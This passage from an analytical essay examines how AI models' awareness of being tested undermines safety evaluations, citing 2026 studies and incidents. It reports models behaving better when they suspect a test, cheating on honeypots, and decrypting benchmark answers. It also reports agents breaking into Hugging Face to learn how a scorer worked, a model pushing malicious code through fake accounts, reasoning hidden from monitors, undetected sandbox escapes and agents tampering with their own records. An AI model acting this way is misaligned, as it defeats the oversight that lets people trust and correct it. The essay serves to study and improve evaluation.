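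Real tests probably share many clues, because developers build scenarios in similar ways and models can read about tests in their training data. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and decrypted its answers. Cam's *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (2026) proposes filtering details of specific tests and oversight methods out of the training data. This would remove a shared source of clues rather than one clue at a time, but Cam's case for it so far rests mostly on intuition and conceptual argument. A capable model might still work out that a scenario is artificial without having read about it.

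A system's suspicion that it is being tested makes the results misleading only if it changes what the system does and is more or less frequent in tests than in ordinary use. A high rate of suspicion in tests is not enough. If a bad system suspected a test just as often in its ordinary work, it would behave well there just as often, and the tests would describe it accurately.

### What researchers measured in 2026

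The Bumpers plan assumed that models would find it hard to tell real opportunities from artificial tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test. This figure is not an estimate of r, because a model can consider that possibility without acting on it.

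Anthropic has measured something closer to r. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, 36% of Opus 5.5's, and 32% of Opus 5's. These figures come from the company's November system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and are cited in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

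Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believed. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) adds that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on tests somebody built, so the claim is only as sound as those tests. cheema objects that the system card hardly estimates whether awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers cannot tell how much less to trust the results.

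Two experiments published that month did measure the effect, with different results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Mythos 5.2, on a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These figures come from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws that nobody had planted as a trap, although it had seldom cheated on peralice's wider set of honeypots.

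Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in ordinary use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and use.

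These results may be compatible, because peralice's line announced a test and also hinted that the test was about behaviour. If so, the simple model leaves out a step, because a bad system has to recognise the test and also know what the testers want in order to pass. A system that recognises 96% of tests and correctly guesses the purpose of half of those has an r of about 48%.

This is less reassuring because agents sometimes try to find out how tests work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

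An agent's awareness that it is being checked weakens the evidence from its good behaviour more than the evidence from its bad behaviour. The same month, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone far beyond a simulated hacking exercise for which AISI had given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

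*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that the setting is simulated. A good system would hardly ever behave this way, so a single case is very informative even though a pass may reveal almost nothing.

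### Evidence from beyond the test

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on 25 expert interviews, identifies four places to look for signs of trouble: a system's activations, its written reasoning, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems. The experts disagreed about whether honeypots provide meaningful evidence. Some of the alternatives depend less on whether the system recognises a test, but each has a weakness.

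A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its output, and its activations may reveal the suspicion. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic looks for this unspoken awareness and studies what happens when it suppresses the activations that represent it. Suppressing these activations is more informative than only reading them, because activations recorded while a model behaves well in a test may not show what it would do otherwise. But researchers have to decide which pattern of activations represents awareness of a test, and that interpretation is another proxy. They may have suppressed the wrong pattern if behaviour stays the same, or disturbed something else as well if it changes.

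A model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring only if the model needs to write down the part that matters. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news summary of those findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any steps, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still find this hard over tens of thousands of words.

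Models can also recognise that someone is reading their reasoning. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less after learning that a monitor was watching. A model's reasoning and behaviour may therefore both look clean because the model recognises that it is being checked, in which case they are not independent evidence.

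Records of ordinary use avoid the problem more simply, because there is no test to recognise. Hsu and Arnesen could detect their gap only because they had such records. But serious opportunities for harm are rare in ordinary work, so a long clean record is little evidence of how an agent would act when one arises, and the first recorded misbehaviour may come after the harm is done. An agent that suspects monitoring in ordinary use may also behave well only because of that suspicion. Matching a test to ordinary use also requires judging which situations are comparable.

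A harmful action can also look harmless in the records. AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor examined their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model, which AISI tested with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The records may also be unreliable, since OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with their own records.

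### Changing the evidence

Researchers can test why a system behaves as it does by changing the supposed reason and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, applied this test to AI agents that answer biology questions from data. They call an answer grounded if it stays the same when an edit leaves the evidence intact, changes or comes with a warning when the evidence disappears, and reverses when the evidence reverses. They prove that the original run alone is not enough to establish that an answer is grounded.

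1. Take any run on the original data, including every visible step and the final answer.
2. Imagine two agents that would both produce exactly this run on those data.
3. Let the agents differ only when the data are altered to support another answer. The first agent switches to the new answer, while the second keeps the old one.
4. The second agent is not grounded, but an evaluator who sees only the original run receives the same information about both agents and must give them the same score.

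Adding evaluators does not help if they all see only the original run, because each one would give both agents the same verdict, however much the evaluators differ in training and methods. The same reasoning applies to an agent that behaves well only in tests. When it recognises a test, it can do exactly what a good agent would do, so evaluators can tell the two apart only by changing the signs of a test or looking beyond the run. The proof does not rule out telling them apart by inspecting their internals, since two agents that would behave differently must differ somewhere inside.

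Zhang and Li then showed that the problem is real. For each of 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, they made versions of the data that preserved, removed or reversed the evidence, and used a statistic chosen beforehand to confirm that each edit had worked. Claude agents got 95% of the questions right with the original data and 83% right with no data. The agents gave the right answer and also responded properly to both the removal and the reversal in only 41% of their runs.

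In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but chose it anyway because it was "the only option left", and the benchmark marked the answer correct. In ten tasks, replacing gene names with meaningless labels raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but they sometimes relied on prior knowledge instead when they could see the gene names.

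AI judges made the same mistake as the benchmark. Zhang and Li gave two judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, the original answer key and a condensed record of each run. Both judges usually scored runs that ignored the reversed data higher than runs that followed it. Asking them to assess whether answers were grounded in the evidence, instead of whether they agreed with the key, greatly reduced this error, but the judges still gave some credit to answers whose evidence was gone.

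Experiments of this kind have limits too. The researcher has to know the right response to each edit, so only 18 of the benchmark's 193 questions qualified. Keeping the old answer after an edit can be justified, since a scientist may reasonably distrust data that contradict well-established biology. An agent may also detect the edit. During development, one agent read a file name left inside a compressed file and discovered that the researchers had swapped some data, so they put every version through the same program to remove such traces. Finally, two agents that respond alike to every version tried so far may still differ on a new one.

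The effect of evaluation awareness is also hard to measure, because researchers can add signs of a test more easily than they can remove them. If a model already classifies its situation as a test, telling it so will change nothing, even if awareness explains all of its good behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen's finding that such a statement made no significant difference is therefore only weak evidence that awareness has no effect. Removing the signs would be more informative, but researchers cannot be certain that they have found them all.

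### Assessors inside the companies

Having separate organisations do the checking also adds independence. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and it compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

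METR's August investigation, which came before these agreements, shows how such terms can affect the evidence. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in their experiments, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also disclose that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

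Having separate organisations test a model removes some shared errors. An outside assessor has less commercial reason to want the model to pass, and may question assumptions the developer's staff take for granted. AISI and Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's behaviour separately, and both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. In Schupbach's terms, this disagreement provides a rival explanation for the next experiment to test.

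Other errors can remain when a different organisation does the checking. A model that recognises a developer's tests may recognise an outsider's just as easily. If one clue gives away every test and r is 50%, half of the bad systems will pass all six checks, three at Anthropic and three at AISI. Assessors who read transcripts the developer selected can miss the same omissions, and assessors who analyse them with the same AI models can make the same mistakes. METR works inside both companies, so an error in its methods could affect what the public learns about each.

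The main advantage of working inside a company is access to evidence other than test results. If the agreed scope allows it, an embedded assessor may compare a model's test results with records of its ordinary use, or examine its activations and training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's remedy would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.
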